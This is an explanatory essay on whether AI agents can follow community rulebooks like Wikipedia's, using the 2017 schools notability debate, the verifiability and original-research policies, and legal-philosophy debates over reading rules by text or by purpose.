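# Can AI agents follow rulebooks whose meaning lives in a community's precedent and discussion?

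## What would it take to follow a rulebook that its community keeps interpreting?

Many online communities govern themselves by rules that their members write, revise and interpret. Wikipedia, which volunteers edit, has one of the most elaborate of these rulebooks. It covers what an article may contain, how editors should treat one another, and which subjects get an article. Anyone can read the rules, but they leave a lot open, and editors fill the gaps by arguing over particular cases and remembering how earlier arguments ended. People now use AI systems to write and edit in such communities, so it matters in practice whether these systems can follow rules whose meaning depends partly on past discussions.

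### A school with no coverage online

Suppose someone has written a short Wikipedia article about a secondary school in a small South Asian town, and another editor has proposed deleting it. A newcomer who wants to weigh in looks up notability, Wikipedia's test for whether a subject merits an article. The page *Articles for deletion/Common outcomes* gives the test as "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". The newcomer searches the web, finds the school's own site and its name on a government list of polling places, and recommends deletion, which is a reasonable answer based on the text of the rule.

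In 2016 it would probably have lost. Until 2017, according to the same page, editors assumed that a secondary school was notable if someone could find sources proving it existed. Anyone with a few years of experience in deletion debates would have known this and recommended keeping the article.

Several discussions about schools then departed from this practice, ending in deletion or in no agreement. In January 2017 an editor asked the whole community, on Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)* (2017), a page for general debate about rules, whether editors should presume that a secondary school is notable once reliable, independent sources verify that it exists. About a hundred people took part over six weeks, and they split roughly evenly. The editors who closed the discussion, which involves reading it and stating its outcome, found that opinion leaned against the presumption but fell short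 of even a rough consensus. They declined to adopt the presumption.

In their closing statement, the closers also asked editors to search more deeply than usual before deleting a school article for lack of coverage. This search should include at least some local print sources, because coverage of schools is often in print and in local media. If it finds nothing, editors should delete the article. They don't need the deeper search if an ordinary one turns up no evidence that the school exists. The closers also discouraged editors from arguing that a school article should be kept because school articles are always kept.

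By March 2017, the newcomer's answer was still wrong, but now because a web search was not enough. The veteran who wrote "keep, we always keep schools" was wrong too. The notability test had not changed, but an editor who had followed the discussion would now search local newspapers, report what turned up, and argue from that.

### How Wikipedia decides

Part of the newcomer's trouble is that Wikipedia's rules differ in authority. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, a policy is a widely accepted standard that all editors should normally follow. Examples are verifiability, which requires that readers can check material against a published source, and no original research, which bans editors' own unpublished conclusions. A guideline sets out best practice and allows occasional exceptions, in which editors decide not to apply a rule to a case that its text covers. An essay is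 the opinion of one or more editors and needs no approval.

Editors use these grades in their arguments. Cullen328, a supporter of the schools presumption, stressed at Wikipedia's village pump that notability is only a guideline, and argued that the general test cannot be all-important because editors already judge academics by how often other scholars cite them, whatever the press coverage. The page that recorded the habit of keeping schools ranks lower still. It is an explanatory essay and carries a notice that past outcomes do not bind future ones. Yet editors cite all these pages by the same kind of capital-letter shortcut, and in a debate "WP:SCHOOLOUTCOMES" looks no less official than "WP:NOR", the shortcut for the original-research policy. The editor who opened the 2017 discussion remarked that many colleagues treated the essay like a guideline.

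New policies on Wikipedia mostly record what experienced editors already do, so a reader used to statutes may also wrongly assume that the written rule determines the practice. An editor may even depart from established practice, see whether anyone objects, and then change the policy page to match. People who follow the letter of a rule but violate its spirit may still face sanctions. The policy page is therefore usually good evidence of what the community accepts, but it is sometimes out of date.

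Most decisions involve no discussion. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. The dispute then moves to the talk page, the discussion page attached to the article. Editors who cannot agree there can post on a noticeboard, where editors interested in a particular rule watch for questions about it, or open a request for comment, a neutrally worded invitation to the wider community, as in the schools case. Proposals to delete an article go to Articles for deletion, where a discussion usually runs for a week. Administrators, who are editors with extra technical powers, can block a disruptive editor but have no authority to decide what an article should contain. A small group of editors, such as one that works together on school articles, cannot exempt those articles from a rule that the wider community accepts.

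Consensus, the standard in all these places, is the outcome best supported by arguments grounded in policy. It requires neither unanimity nor a majority, and "I just like it" usually counts for nothing. In a large or bitter discussion, consensus is judged by a closer, an experienced editor who took no part in it. The closers of the schools discussion explained how they weighed the arguments. They rejected the arguments that schools matter to their communities, that Wikipedia had always kept articles about them, and that those articles attract new editors. They set aside the fear of a flood of deletion proposals as irrelevant. But they credited the same side with a valid point about how hard it is to find sources on schools, and with a very strong one about bias, since dropping the presumption would most hurt schools whose coverage is not online.

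When editors reach no consensus, the result depends on the kind of question. An article proposed for deletion normally stays, and when a change to an article's text is disputed, the earlier version usually stands. Contentious material about a living person is often removed instead. An editor can know the disputed rule well without knowing these defaults.

Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that closers pick a winner among competing views instead of seeking a compromise. He cites an advice essay for closers, which recommends weighting arguments by their strength and disregarding any that lack a basis in policy. The schools closing fits this charge only partly, because the side that didn't get the presumption it wanted still got the deeper search.

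A more detailed attack comes from the Wikipedia editor Herostratus, in *Understanding SCHOOLOUTCOMES*. Herostratus counted 49 people for the presumption and 46 against, and does not dispute the finding of no consensus, but does dispute the closers' further finding that the community had rejected "we keep schools because we always keep schools" as circular. Of the 29 editors who mentioned the outcomes page by name, Herostratus put 15 against citing it and 11 in favour, and only four had called it circular. Herostratus thought a change of this size needed the support of about 70 per cent of participants. To reach that, some twenty of the presumption's supporters would have had to join the 46 opponents in objecting to the citation, and Herostratus found hardly any among the 29 who did. A headcount cannot refute a closing under a policy that ranks argument above numbers, but this one does raise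 the question of whether it was the closers, rather than the community, who rejected the argument.

Other communities work similarly on a smaller scale. A subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit, typically has a short list of rules, and members learn what "low-effort post" means from what the moderators remove. Open-source software projects publish instructions for contributors, but newcomers learn what counts as adequate testing from the maintainers' comments on earlier submissions. In these communities, fewer people decide what the rules mean, and more of their reasoning may stay private.

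### How a rule reaches a model or an agent

A large language model (a model, for short) is a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce text. Given the school article and the notability test, it can judge whether the school is notable and give reasons. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read pages, make edits and post replies over many steps. It can therefore search for newspaper coverage of the school, whereas a model without tools can judge only the sources it is given.

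A model may learn some of the rulebook in training. Wikipedia's policies and discussion archives are public, and a model trained on them may already have learned a good deal about school articles. But its knowledge stops at its training cutoff, and it may blend the years of debates in which editors kept school articles because they always had with the later closing that discouraged that reason.

An operator can instead put the rule in the model's instructions. The wording is then exact and can be current, but the model has only what the operator thought to include. If that is only the notability guideline, the model is in the same position as a newcomer who has read the guideline but not the community's precedents and discussions about it.

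An agent can also find the rule itself, by following links or by retrieval. Retrieval means searching a store of documents or past cases and adding the closest matches to the model's input. The passage that decides the school's case is in an archived village pump discussion. To use it, the agent has to suspect that such a passage exists, find it, and distinguish the closing statement from the hundred or so individual opinions below it.

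### Applying, predicting and taking part

Following a rulebook like this one takes three abilities that are easy to confuse: applying its rules, predicting what the community will decide, and joining the discussions that settle what the rules mean. Applying a rule means judging a case under it, such as whether a particular school passes given its sources. The reasons for that judgment have to hold up under the rule as the community understands it, whereas a prediction only has to match the result. A contribution to the discussion has to be something that other editors can answer and that a closer has grounds to weigh.

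A precedent is a past decision treated as a reason to decide a similar case the same way, which requires more than a high rate of recurrence. Before 2017, a simple program could have predicted the fate of most school articles on Wikipedia by answering "keep" whenever the subject was a secondary school that existed. It would not have needed to open a single source, and its predictions would not have shown whether a given school had any coverage. When the closers at Wikipedia's village pump ruled on the outcomes page, they let it stand as a statement of what usually happens to school articles, but warned that future closers might discount anyone who offered it as a reason.

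An agent can also follow the rule and still predict the outcome badly. An agent that in 2018 searches the local newspapers, finds nothing about the school and recommends deletion has applied the rule as the closers left it. But Herostratus maintains that editors almost always keep valid articles on secondary schools and that February 2017 changed nothing. If so, the agent may be a poor forecaster, because enough people will turn up to argue for keeping the article. Wikipedia's deletion outcomes page, however, describes a real change after 2017. Because the two accounts conflict, anyone building an agent to predict outcomes would have to check the actual deletion results.

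Neither ability would have been much use in the 2017 discussion. Its participants were arguing over what the rule for schools should be, and a correct forecast of "no consensus" would have given them nothing to respond to. One supporter argued that newspapers with no online presence might cover a school in the developing world widely, and that the mostly Western, English-speaking participants in deletion debates would struggle to find them. An opponent worried that private and for-profit schools could use a guaranteed article for promotion, and the supporter offered to leave private schools out. Another editor, TonyBallioni, wanted to separate private schools, such as a boarding school set up by nuns, from for-profit ones, such as a diploma mill. The opponent answered that without independent sources it is too hard to tell which is which. No version of this compromise was adopted, but the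 point about print newspapers made it into the closing statement and became part of what later editors have to do before they delete an article about a school. An agent able to take part would have to come up with arguments like these, understand the objections to them, and concede when an objection is good.

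## How did verifiability and no original research come to mean what they mean?

The schools debate was about how hard editors should look for sources before deleting an article. Two older policies, verifiability and no original research, govern what editors may do with the sources they find. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) dates the verifiability page to August 2003 and the original-research page to December of that year. Each policy can be stated in a sentence, but editors have argued for years over how it applies in particular cases.

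### "Verifiability, not truth"

For years the opening of the verifiability policy said that "the threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, a blog post about the policy and one of its critics, quotes the explanation that followed, which is that the test is whether readers can check that a reliable source has already published the material, whatever editors believe about it. This was practical because strangers on the internet can usually settle whether a book says something, even though they can rarely settle who is right about a war or a medicine. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, says this moved disputes from truth to the choice and use of sources.

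The phrase "verifiability, not truth" left open what to do when a reliable source is wrong. Suppose a respected newspaper reports that a school opened in 1952, but an editor who went there knows that it opened in 1925. One reading is that the article should say 1952, regardless of what the editor knows. Another is that the editor can't add 1925 without a source, but nobody has to include 1952.

Wikipedia's essay on verifiability and truth takes the second reading, explaining that verifiability was meant as a necessary condition for inclusion, never a sufficient one. It also blames heavy reliance on the phrase for errors that appeared in articles simply because a reliable source had published them. It proposes "verifiability and truth" instead, which would have editors look up a source's own sources and search for opposing accounts. The essay concedes the main opposing argument, that editors'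 lives are easier when they leave the facts to outside experts and don't fight over what each of them believes.

In October 2011, editors proposed rewording the policy in Wikipedia's verifiability RfC (2011), a request for comment. One supporter, TransporterMan, liked the proposal mainly because the new opening stated that verifiability is required for inclusion but does not guarantee it. After a long argument about truth broke out, TransporterMan added that this support was for both parts of the proposal together, not for either part alone. Anyone who later counted the supporters would have needed that second comment to know what TransporterMan supported.

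By April 2024 the phrase had moved to a footnote. The main text of Wikipedia's verifiability policy now requires that a reliable source has published a fact before editors add it, even if they are sure of it. A separate passage, headed "Verifiability does not guarantee inclusion", lets editors agree to leave out material that has a source. Under this wording the editor still can't add 1925 from memory, but can ask the others to leave 1952 out. The footnote describes the old phrase as an earlier expression of the same principle, so by the community's own account only the wording changed.

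Wikipedia's essay on verifying different types of statement still uses the old wording, stating that the policy "is clear that the criterion for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". An editor or agent that finds this essay before the policy will start from a slogan the community has retired.

### Which source, and who has to find it

The policy asks for reliable sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", but reliability depends on the claim as well as the publication. According to Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors use the word "source" for the work itself, its author, the publication and the publisher, each of which can affect reliability. A good newspaper can support the date a school opened, but not a claim that a drug cures malaria. The school's own website did not help show that the school was notable, but it can support the name of the head teacher,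 because people and organisations may serve as sources on themselves for claims that are neither self-serving nor surprising. Surprising claims need several high-quality sources.

The policy leaves the rest to discussion. Editors judge a source's reliability in context, often separately for each use, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a paper most of whose authors work at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. Editors of the English edition hold biomedical articles to a stricter standard and sometimes defer to groups that specialise in a subject. Other language editions interpret and enforce their policies in their own ways. Even the English edition's list of frequently disputed sources only summarises what editors currently agree on.

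The burden of proof also moves during a dispute. It starts with the editor who adds or restores material, who can meet it by citing a reliable source that directly supports the text. Once an editor has done this in good faith, a footnote to the policy requires anyone who removes the material to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or undue emphasis. If editors then dispute whether the material belongs in the article, those who want to include it have to win consensus.

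Editors must judge how quickly to remove unsourced text. The policy says they "may" remove it, and a footnote quotes Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, who wrote in 2006 that they should do so "aggressively". Another footnote warns that some editors object to people who delete unsourced text often and on a large scale, and the policy suggests adding a "citation needed" tag as an interim step. However, editors should remove unsourced contentious material about living people at once. An agent that deleted every uncited sentence could point to the word "may", but it would still provoke the objections described in the second footnote.

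### From fringe theories to combined sources

The rule against original research began as a response to people with theories of their own. *Wikipedian Self-Governance in Action* (Beschastnikh, Kriplean and McDonald, 2008) traces the idea to a message Wales posted in September 2003. He wrote that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true and its author can prove it.

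The rule now covers much more. Wikipedia's no original research policy, as it stood in April 2024, excludes any fact, allegation or idea that no reliable source has published. It also excludes synthesis, combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has made that argument about the same topic. Wales defended this extension too. The policy quotes him as saying that some people who understand why Wikipedia shouldn't build new theories of physics from published experiments fail to see that the same applies to history.

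The policy's simplest example is a sentence that states the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace and continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars". A second version changes "but" to "and" and inserts "only" before the number, so the same facts imply the opposite verdict on the UN. Both versions are original research unless a reliable source has combined the facts in that way.

A longer example comes from a real article about two authors, whom the policy calls Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references out of another writer's book. An editor added a paragraph describing how a Harvard writing manual defines plagiarism and suggesting that Jones hadn't committed it. The paragraph was original research because no source had applied the manual to the dispute.

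The ban on original research still lets editors paraphrase and translate sources. They can also do routine calculations, such as adding numbers or working out someone's age, provided they agree that the result is correct and "a meaningful reflection of the sources". Wikipedia's page on combining sources adds that a single sentence can rest on several sources even when none of them contains all of it. The policy doesn't apply to talk pages, so editors there can reason about whether a newspaper got its figures wrong, although they couldn't publish that reasoning in the article.

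### One sentence in three versions

In the secondary school example, the education department might publish the school's enrolment for each year, with 400 pupils in 2012 and 600 in 2020. A local newspaper might report that a new head teacher started in 2012.

The no original research policy almost always allows basic arithmetic. If a department reports that enrolment was 400 in 2012 and 600 in 2020, an editor could write that it rose by 50 per cent, even if the department never published that percentage, because anyone can redo the sum from the cited numbers. But the policy warns against comparing statistics produced by different methods. That warning would apply if the department had begun to include evening students in 2016.

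The next version, "After a new head teacher arrived in 2012, enrolment rose by 50 per cent", breaks the policy, which forbids implied conclusions as well as stated ones. Each half has a source, and the sentence doesn't explicitly credit the head teacher. But readers will infer that the head teacher caused the growth, a conclusion found in neither source, and the real cause may have been a neighbouring school closing. An editor who wanted to keep the sentence would need a reliable source that links the growth to the head teacher.

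The third version is "Between 2012 and 2020 the school had 510 pupils on average." Supporters would say this is just adding and dividing, and takes no view about the school. Opponents would answer that the department published no average, that the editor chose the period and the method, and that the resulting number hides how much the school grew. The policy's wording can't settle this, because it allows such calculations only if editors agree that the result reflects the sources.

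Real editors have argued over almost the same case. *Community, Consensus, Coercion, Control* (Kriplean, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2007) describes a talk page where contributors debated including a mean that one of them had calculated from US government data. One argued that extrapolating from available data is not original research. Another quoted the policy, which at the time banned any new synthesis of published data "that serves to advance a position". The contributors decided to leave the mean out, though it is hard to see what position it would have advanced.

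On the talk page of another article, about an ideology the researchers disguised as "Panism", an editor argued that Panism opposes authority, so an authoritarian economic system cannot be Panist. When accused of synthesis, the editor replied that "simple deductive reasoning is not original research", and that reading prevailed. Both decisions look reversed under the 2024 wording, which usually allows editors to do arithmetic but requires a source for "A and B, therefore C".

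Sometimes a few connecting words make a sentence seem like original research. In a March 2024 thread in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 51* (2024), an archive of editors' questions about this policy, an editor called Vegan416 wanted to mention that the Roman writer Seneca had associated mice with eating cheese. Vegan416 had tried to describe only what is in Seneca's text. Remsense answered that a bare quotation would feel less like original research, because the connecting clauses might suggest that Seneca was the first to make the association. Remsense called such questions "murky" and said this was why editors like to rely on secondary sources, which would already contain the interpretation. Vegan416 had no stake in the mice example but wanted to understand the definition, and proposed another wording.

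Citing more sources doesn't always end such a dispute. In *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 37* (2016), Msnicki cited seven sources for the claim that Timothy Leary, the psychologist known for promoting LSD, was a philosopher. Two editors still objected that this was original research.

### How editors use the two policies

The talk pages about the mean and about Panism come from a study designed to find conflict. Kriplean and colleagues considered only talk pages on the English Wikipedia that had at least 250 revisions as of November 2006. They looked for months of unusually heavy activity on both the article and its talk page, and sampled 69 such periods, each with between 10 and 100 pages of discussion. The sample covered several categories of articles, including those that editors had marked as controversial and those that had won Wikipedia's award for quality. Because the sample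 was selected for conflict, it shows how editors argue when they disagree but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In these discussions the researchers found seven common "power plays", or attempts to claim legitimate control over an article. One is to present an earlier decision as final. In one dispute, a newcomer wanted a scientific article to cover the social side of its topic, and cited the neutrality policy and the guideline that encourages editors to be bold. A regular editor compared this to "a kid just out of high school arguing points of constitutional law" and said that the principles have "an established meaning" which longtime editors understand much better. The regular may have been right about the policies, but a group that only wanted to keep outsiders away from its article could have made the same argument, and the newcomer had no quick way to tell the difference.

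Some evidence suggests that usage settled down. Beschastnikh and colleagues counted every link to a policy or guideline on the talk pages up to November 2006. The four most cited pages received 40 per cent of the links, and no original research had risen to second place overall. Policies about attributing claims to sources received a growing share of the links. Administrators and ordinary registered editors came to cite policies in nearly the same proportions. In a typical week, more than a tenth of the people who cited a policy were doing so for the first time, and they chose one of the five most popular policies about as often as veterans did.

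These counts show which policies editors cited, but editors who cite the same policy can disagree about what it means. The editors who rejected the mean and those who argued over Panism linked to the same policy, so the data doesn't distinguish them. Software also distorted the counts. The most cited page, which asks people to sign their comments, ranked first because a popular editing tool inserted the link automatically.

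Heaberlin and DeDeo studied the written rules themselves over a longer period. Starting from one page and following links, they collected 1,976 pages about Wikipedia's norms as they stood in August 2015. Only 169 were policies or guidelines, while 1,255 were essays. More than half of the policies and guidelines existed by May 2005, before the number of active editors had reached a fifth of its peak. By that peak, in March 2007, over 80 per cent of the policies and guidelines existed, but less than a third of the essays and other commentary did. In 2015 verifiability ranked second and no original research ninth by how easily a reader following links could reach them.

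So a small early group wrote most of the rules, and a much larger group wrote most of the commentary. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that editors who dislike an early norm may do better with "reinterpretation, rather than replacement". That fits the history of "verifiability, not truth", but they offer it as one possible explanation, and links between pages can't show why editors chose to write an essay. The links also can't show what a page said at a given time, so verifiability could stay near the top of the ranking while editors rewrote its best-known sentence.

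The 2006 data suggest that anyone can cite a policy, but later studies suggest that few people can make an interpretation official. Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues (2025), in *Templates and sovereignty*, examined edits and comments on 15 rules over 15 years, mainly in the English and Spanish editions of Wikipedia. They found that a very small number of editors decide how much authority a page has by placing the banner that labels it. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Who Decides What Stays and Why?*, analysed 47,030 deletion discussions on Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. Hundreds of editors took part each year, but a small and shrinking group closed the discussions.

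Many discussions never reach a decision. Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, published a dataset of 7,316 requests for comment from the English Wikipedia. Im and three colleagues had analysed these requests and interviewed ten people who often close them. MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* reports that closers formally ended about 57 per cent of the requests. Some of the others ended informally because nearly everyone agreed, but about a third of the total lapsed, for reasons that included vague or biased opening questions, long quarrels that nobody wanted to read, and topics too obscure to attract outsiders.

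The researchers also built a model that predicted with about 75 per cent accuracy whether a request would lapse, using features such as its length and the experience of its participants. It didn't predict what the editors would decide. A lapsed request makes it hard to learn what a policy means because it leaves the arguments without a closing statement. Changing the policy page is harder still. The Signpost (2026) complains that Wikipedia and its sister projects have added formal and implied thresholds to the usual difficulty of changing an organisation.

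### When the text is enough

The rules are less uncertain in daily use than all this attention to disputes can make them look. According to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*, editors were opening only about two requests for comment a day in 2024, down from about three before 2021, and a typical one drew between five and 20 people. An earlier study, which Beschastnikh and colleagues cite, found that almost 8 per cent of talk-page posts referred to a policy or guideline. The busy talk pages that Kriplean and colleagues sampled from made up 0.3 per cent of all talk pages but held 51 per cent of the links to policy, and policy rarely came up on most of the others.

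A careful newcomer could also answer many questions correctly on the first day from the wording of the policy pages alone. A direct quotation needs a citation, and an unsourced accusation against a living person must be removed. Nobody needs to cite a source for Paris being the capital of France, which the original-research policy gives as an example of a statement that is verifiable even if no one has verified it.

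The low number of disputes is weaker evidence that the text is clear, because an edit can also survive when nobody looked closely or when its author copied the conventions of similar articles. Johnson and colleagues do report that sentences without citations have become steadily rarer on the English Wikipedia over the past ten years, which suggests that editors increasingly follow the plainest part of the verifiability policy. Synthesis is harder to catch by routine checking. The sentence about the new head teacher has a good source for each half, so it would pass any check that only compared each fact with its citation.

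## Can the words of a rule settle how it applies?

A newcomer can tell from Wikipedia's policy pages alone that an unsourced accusation against a living person must be removed, but not whether "510 pupils on average" is routine arithmetic or original research. Judges applying statutes face a similar mix of easy and hard questions, and legal philosophers have long disagreed about what makes the easy ones easy. Some think the words themselves are enough, while others think readers also rely on the rule's purpose, the habits of the people who use it, or earlier decisions under it. If the second group is right, a newcomer who has only the words is missing something even in cases that look simple.

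### A settled core and an uncertain edge

The standard example in this debate is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), used it against the American "realists" of the 1930s, the most extreme of whom denied that rules control what courts decide. Hart wrote that the rule plainly forbids a car, but he questioned whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people could not use general words to regulate behaviour unless each word had some standard instance that nobody doubts. In his terms, a word has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instance and lack others.

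Logic can't decide a case in the penumbra, because it only shows what follows once somebody has classified the thing as a vehicle. Judges have to make that choice, and Hart thought they should base it on the rule's purpose. He describes a judge who instead takes three features of an ordinary car, that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats them as the test of a vehicle everywhere. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the effect on the park. An agent that reduced Wikipedia's notability test to a count of independent web pages would make a similar mistake.

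Hart still considered the core fully binding. He refused to treat the aims behind a rule as part of the rule, because every question would then seem open to reconsideration, and "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". On this view, a policy page settles many cases by itself, including the accusation against a living person, which is in the core. The average number of pupils is in the penumbra, where editors have to choose and a newcomer can't know how they have been choosing.

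Some rules have hardly any core. The law professor Frederick Schauer, in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), mentions a Montana law that required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". The phrase "significant coverage" in Wikipedia's notability test is nearly as vague. Even a precise term can become vague when something unforeseen happens, a possibility that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. The philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated it with a bird that meets every known test for a goldfinch and then explodes. Similarly, if a newspaper with an excellent reputation for fact-checking started printing articles written by a language model, it might be unclear whether it still counted as a reliable source under Wikipedia's verifiability policy.

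Schauer also points out that a meaning can be plain to one group and obscure to everyone else. Lawyers readily understand "bailment", and "speech" means something different to a constitutional lawyer than to most other people. For years, umpires in baseball's two major leagues applied different strike zones under the same rulebook, and an umpire who used the other league's zone would still have been wrong.

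This makes the newcomer's position harder than the park example suggests. "Original research" sounds like laboratory science, but on Wikipedia it also covers joining two published facts with a "but" that implies a new conclusion. Any regular editor would call this obvious. A reader who knows the text but not the practice may therefore be wrong about the rule's core as well as unsure about its penumbra, and won't necessarily feel any doubt.

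### Whether easy cases depend on a purpose

Lon Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply printed alongside Hart's article, denied that words alone settle even the easy cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other residents think it an eyesore and object that the rule forbids vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. He argued that an ordinary car is an easy case because it would have to stay out whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot. In his view, readers take the purpose into account so quickly that they think they have only read the words.

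Fuller's other example is a law that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a late train and snoring. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law. Most readers will feel the judge has done well, although only the passenger was asleep.

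Schauer thinks the station is the better example, because a truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer count as a vehicle, whereas the passenger is asleep by any definition. He also argues that Fuller's examples undermine part of Fuller's own theory. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody could have cited the rule against them. The truck is a problem because it is a vehicle, and people know that before they ask what the rule is for. Fuller does show that following a rule's words can lead to a bad answer, and that somebody must then decide whether to accept it.

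Schauer reports that in 1983 Hart moved closer to Fuller by accepting that a legal system could use purpose or intention, and not only wording, to mark off the core of its rules. Fuller, however, held that reading for purpose is part of what makes something law, while Hart saw it as an option, perhaps a good one. Fuller would probably also have been readier than Hart to defend a judge who sets aside both the wording and the purpose of a rule in order to be fair. Brian Tamanaha, in the blog post *Revisting Hart v. Fuller* (2008), saw a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. Schauer thinks each man was partly right, because American courts do often prefer a sensible result to a literal one, but law also includes people following a rule's wording outside court, as when a driver with a family and a picnic in the truck reads the sign at the gate and turns round.

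If communities can choose how to read their rules, Wikipedia has leaned towards Fuller's view that rules should be read for their purpose. It has sanctions for following the letter of a rule against its spirit, and its policy "Ignore all rules" tells editors to disregard any rule that stops them from improving the encyclopedia. Policy pages include long explanations, from which a newcomer can work out that the notability test can serve both to keep out promotion and to ensure that there is enough published material for an accurate article. It is harder to learn from those pages how much weight editors give to each aim.

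### The case for keeping to the words

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the United States Supreme Court until 2016, was the best-known defender of textualism, the view that judges should apply what a law's words fairly mean, not its unstated aims. In *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System* (1995), a pair of lectures, he attacks an 1892 Supreme Court decision about a New York church that had hired an Englishman as its rector. A statute made it illegal to help a foreigner immigrate under a contract for "labor or service of any kind". It listed exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergy. The court admitted that the contract fell within the letter of the statute, but excused the church because it thought Congress had meant only manual labour. Scalia replies that if Congress had meant only manual labour, it had no reason to exempt singers.

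Scalia's main argument is about fair notice. The Roman emperor Nero supposedly posted his edicts high on pillars so that people would break them without knowing, and Scalia thinks it is just as tyrannical to hold people to what lawmakers meant but did not enact. He also argues that a judge told to find out what the legislature meant, apart from what it wrote, will ask what a sensible person would have meant and usually arrive at the judge's own opinion. His earlier essay *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), which concerns rules made by courts, adds an argument from equal treatment. Children will accept a ban on afternoon television, but not a brother or sister being allowed to watch when they can't. A judge who has announced a general rule is also bound by it in the next case, where the more sympathetic party may be on the other side.

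Textualism doesn't require literal reading. One statute lengthened the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm during a drug crime, and the Supreme Court applied it to a man who had offered an unloaded gun in exchange for cocaine. Justice Scalia, a textualist, dissented. He explains that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's antique cane hanging in the hall. He would also correct an obvious slip of the pen, such as "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense. He looks for the meaning that a reasonable reader would take from the words, read together with the rest of the law, and that reader already has to know a good deal.

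This argument protects people like the newcomer to Wikipedia, who has a real grievance if editors delete a new article because of an unwritten habit or reprimand the newcomer for following a policy page. A textualist would also tell the newcomer not to spend long in the archives. Scalia objected to courts interpreting statutes by reading what individual legislators said about them, and he quoted a Senate debate in which a committee chairman admitted that he hadn't finished reading his own committee's report. The individual opinions in the schools debate have no better claim to be the rule than legislators' remarks do, but the closing statement has a better one because the closers' job is to state the outcome.

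The other half of Scalia's case is that judges owe obedience to the text because an elected legislature passed it. This fits Wikipedia badly, because Wikipedia has no legislature and its policy pages mostly follow practice. When a page and practice diverge, it isn't obvious which of them the community has adopted. Vague wording is another difficulty. Lawson and Calabresi, in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law* (2014), argue that even the US Constitution often lays down open standards where Scalia would prefer firm rules. Wikipedia's "reliable" and "significant" are also open standards, so even a reader who is loyal to the text has to use judgement.

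Another defence of following a rule's words doesn't depend on who enacted them. Schauer accepts that a rule will sometimes give a wrong or even silly answer, because the alternative is to let every judge, official or police officer rewrite it. The Supreme Court once enforced a deadline of "prior to December 31" exactly as written, although Congress had very probably meant to include the last day of the year. An official who may set a rule aside whenever it gives the wrong result is in effect deciding each case on its merits. That is fine if the official is wise, but rules are useful when some officials are biased, badly informed or mistaken and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

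Wikipedia's verifiability policy, for example, keeps out a school's correct opening date, 1925, when an editor learned it by visiting the school. The encyclopedia is worse off in that single case. But other editors can't distinguish this visitor from the many strangers who are equally sure of something false, so an exception for people who really know would in practice exempt all of them. A new editor or an agent does better here by following the policy's text than by acting directly on its purpose, an accurate encyclopedia, because other editors would revert the addition of 1925.

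### What makes any reading correct

Hart and Scalia take it for granted that words such as "vehicle" have settled uses, and Fuller mostly does too. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asks what makes a use settled. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil answers correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and sincerely believes that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand each new explanation too. If every rule needed an interpretation before anyone could follow it, each interpretation would need another, and "no course of action could be determined by a rule".

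Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant another function, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum when both are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit both functions. You can't appeal to the instructions you learned, such as counting two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke concludes that no fact about you, considered in isolation, makes 125 the answer you meant. He argues that we call it correct because people who have learned to add agree on it, and that we stop counting someone as an adder if their answers differ from ours too often.

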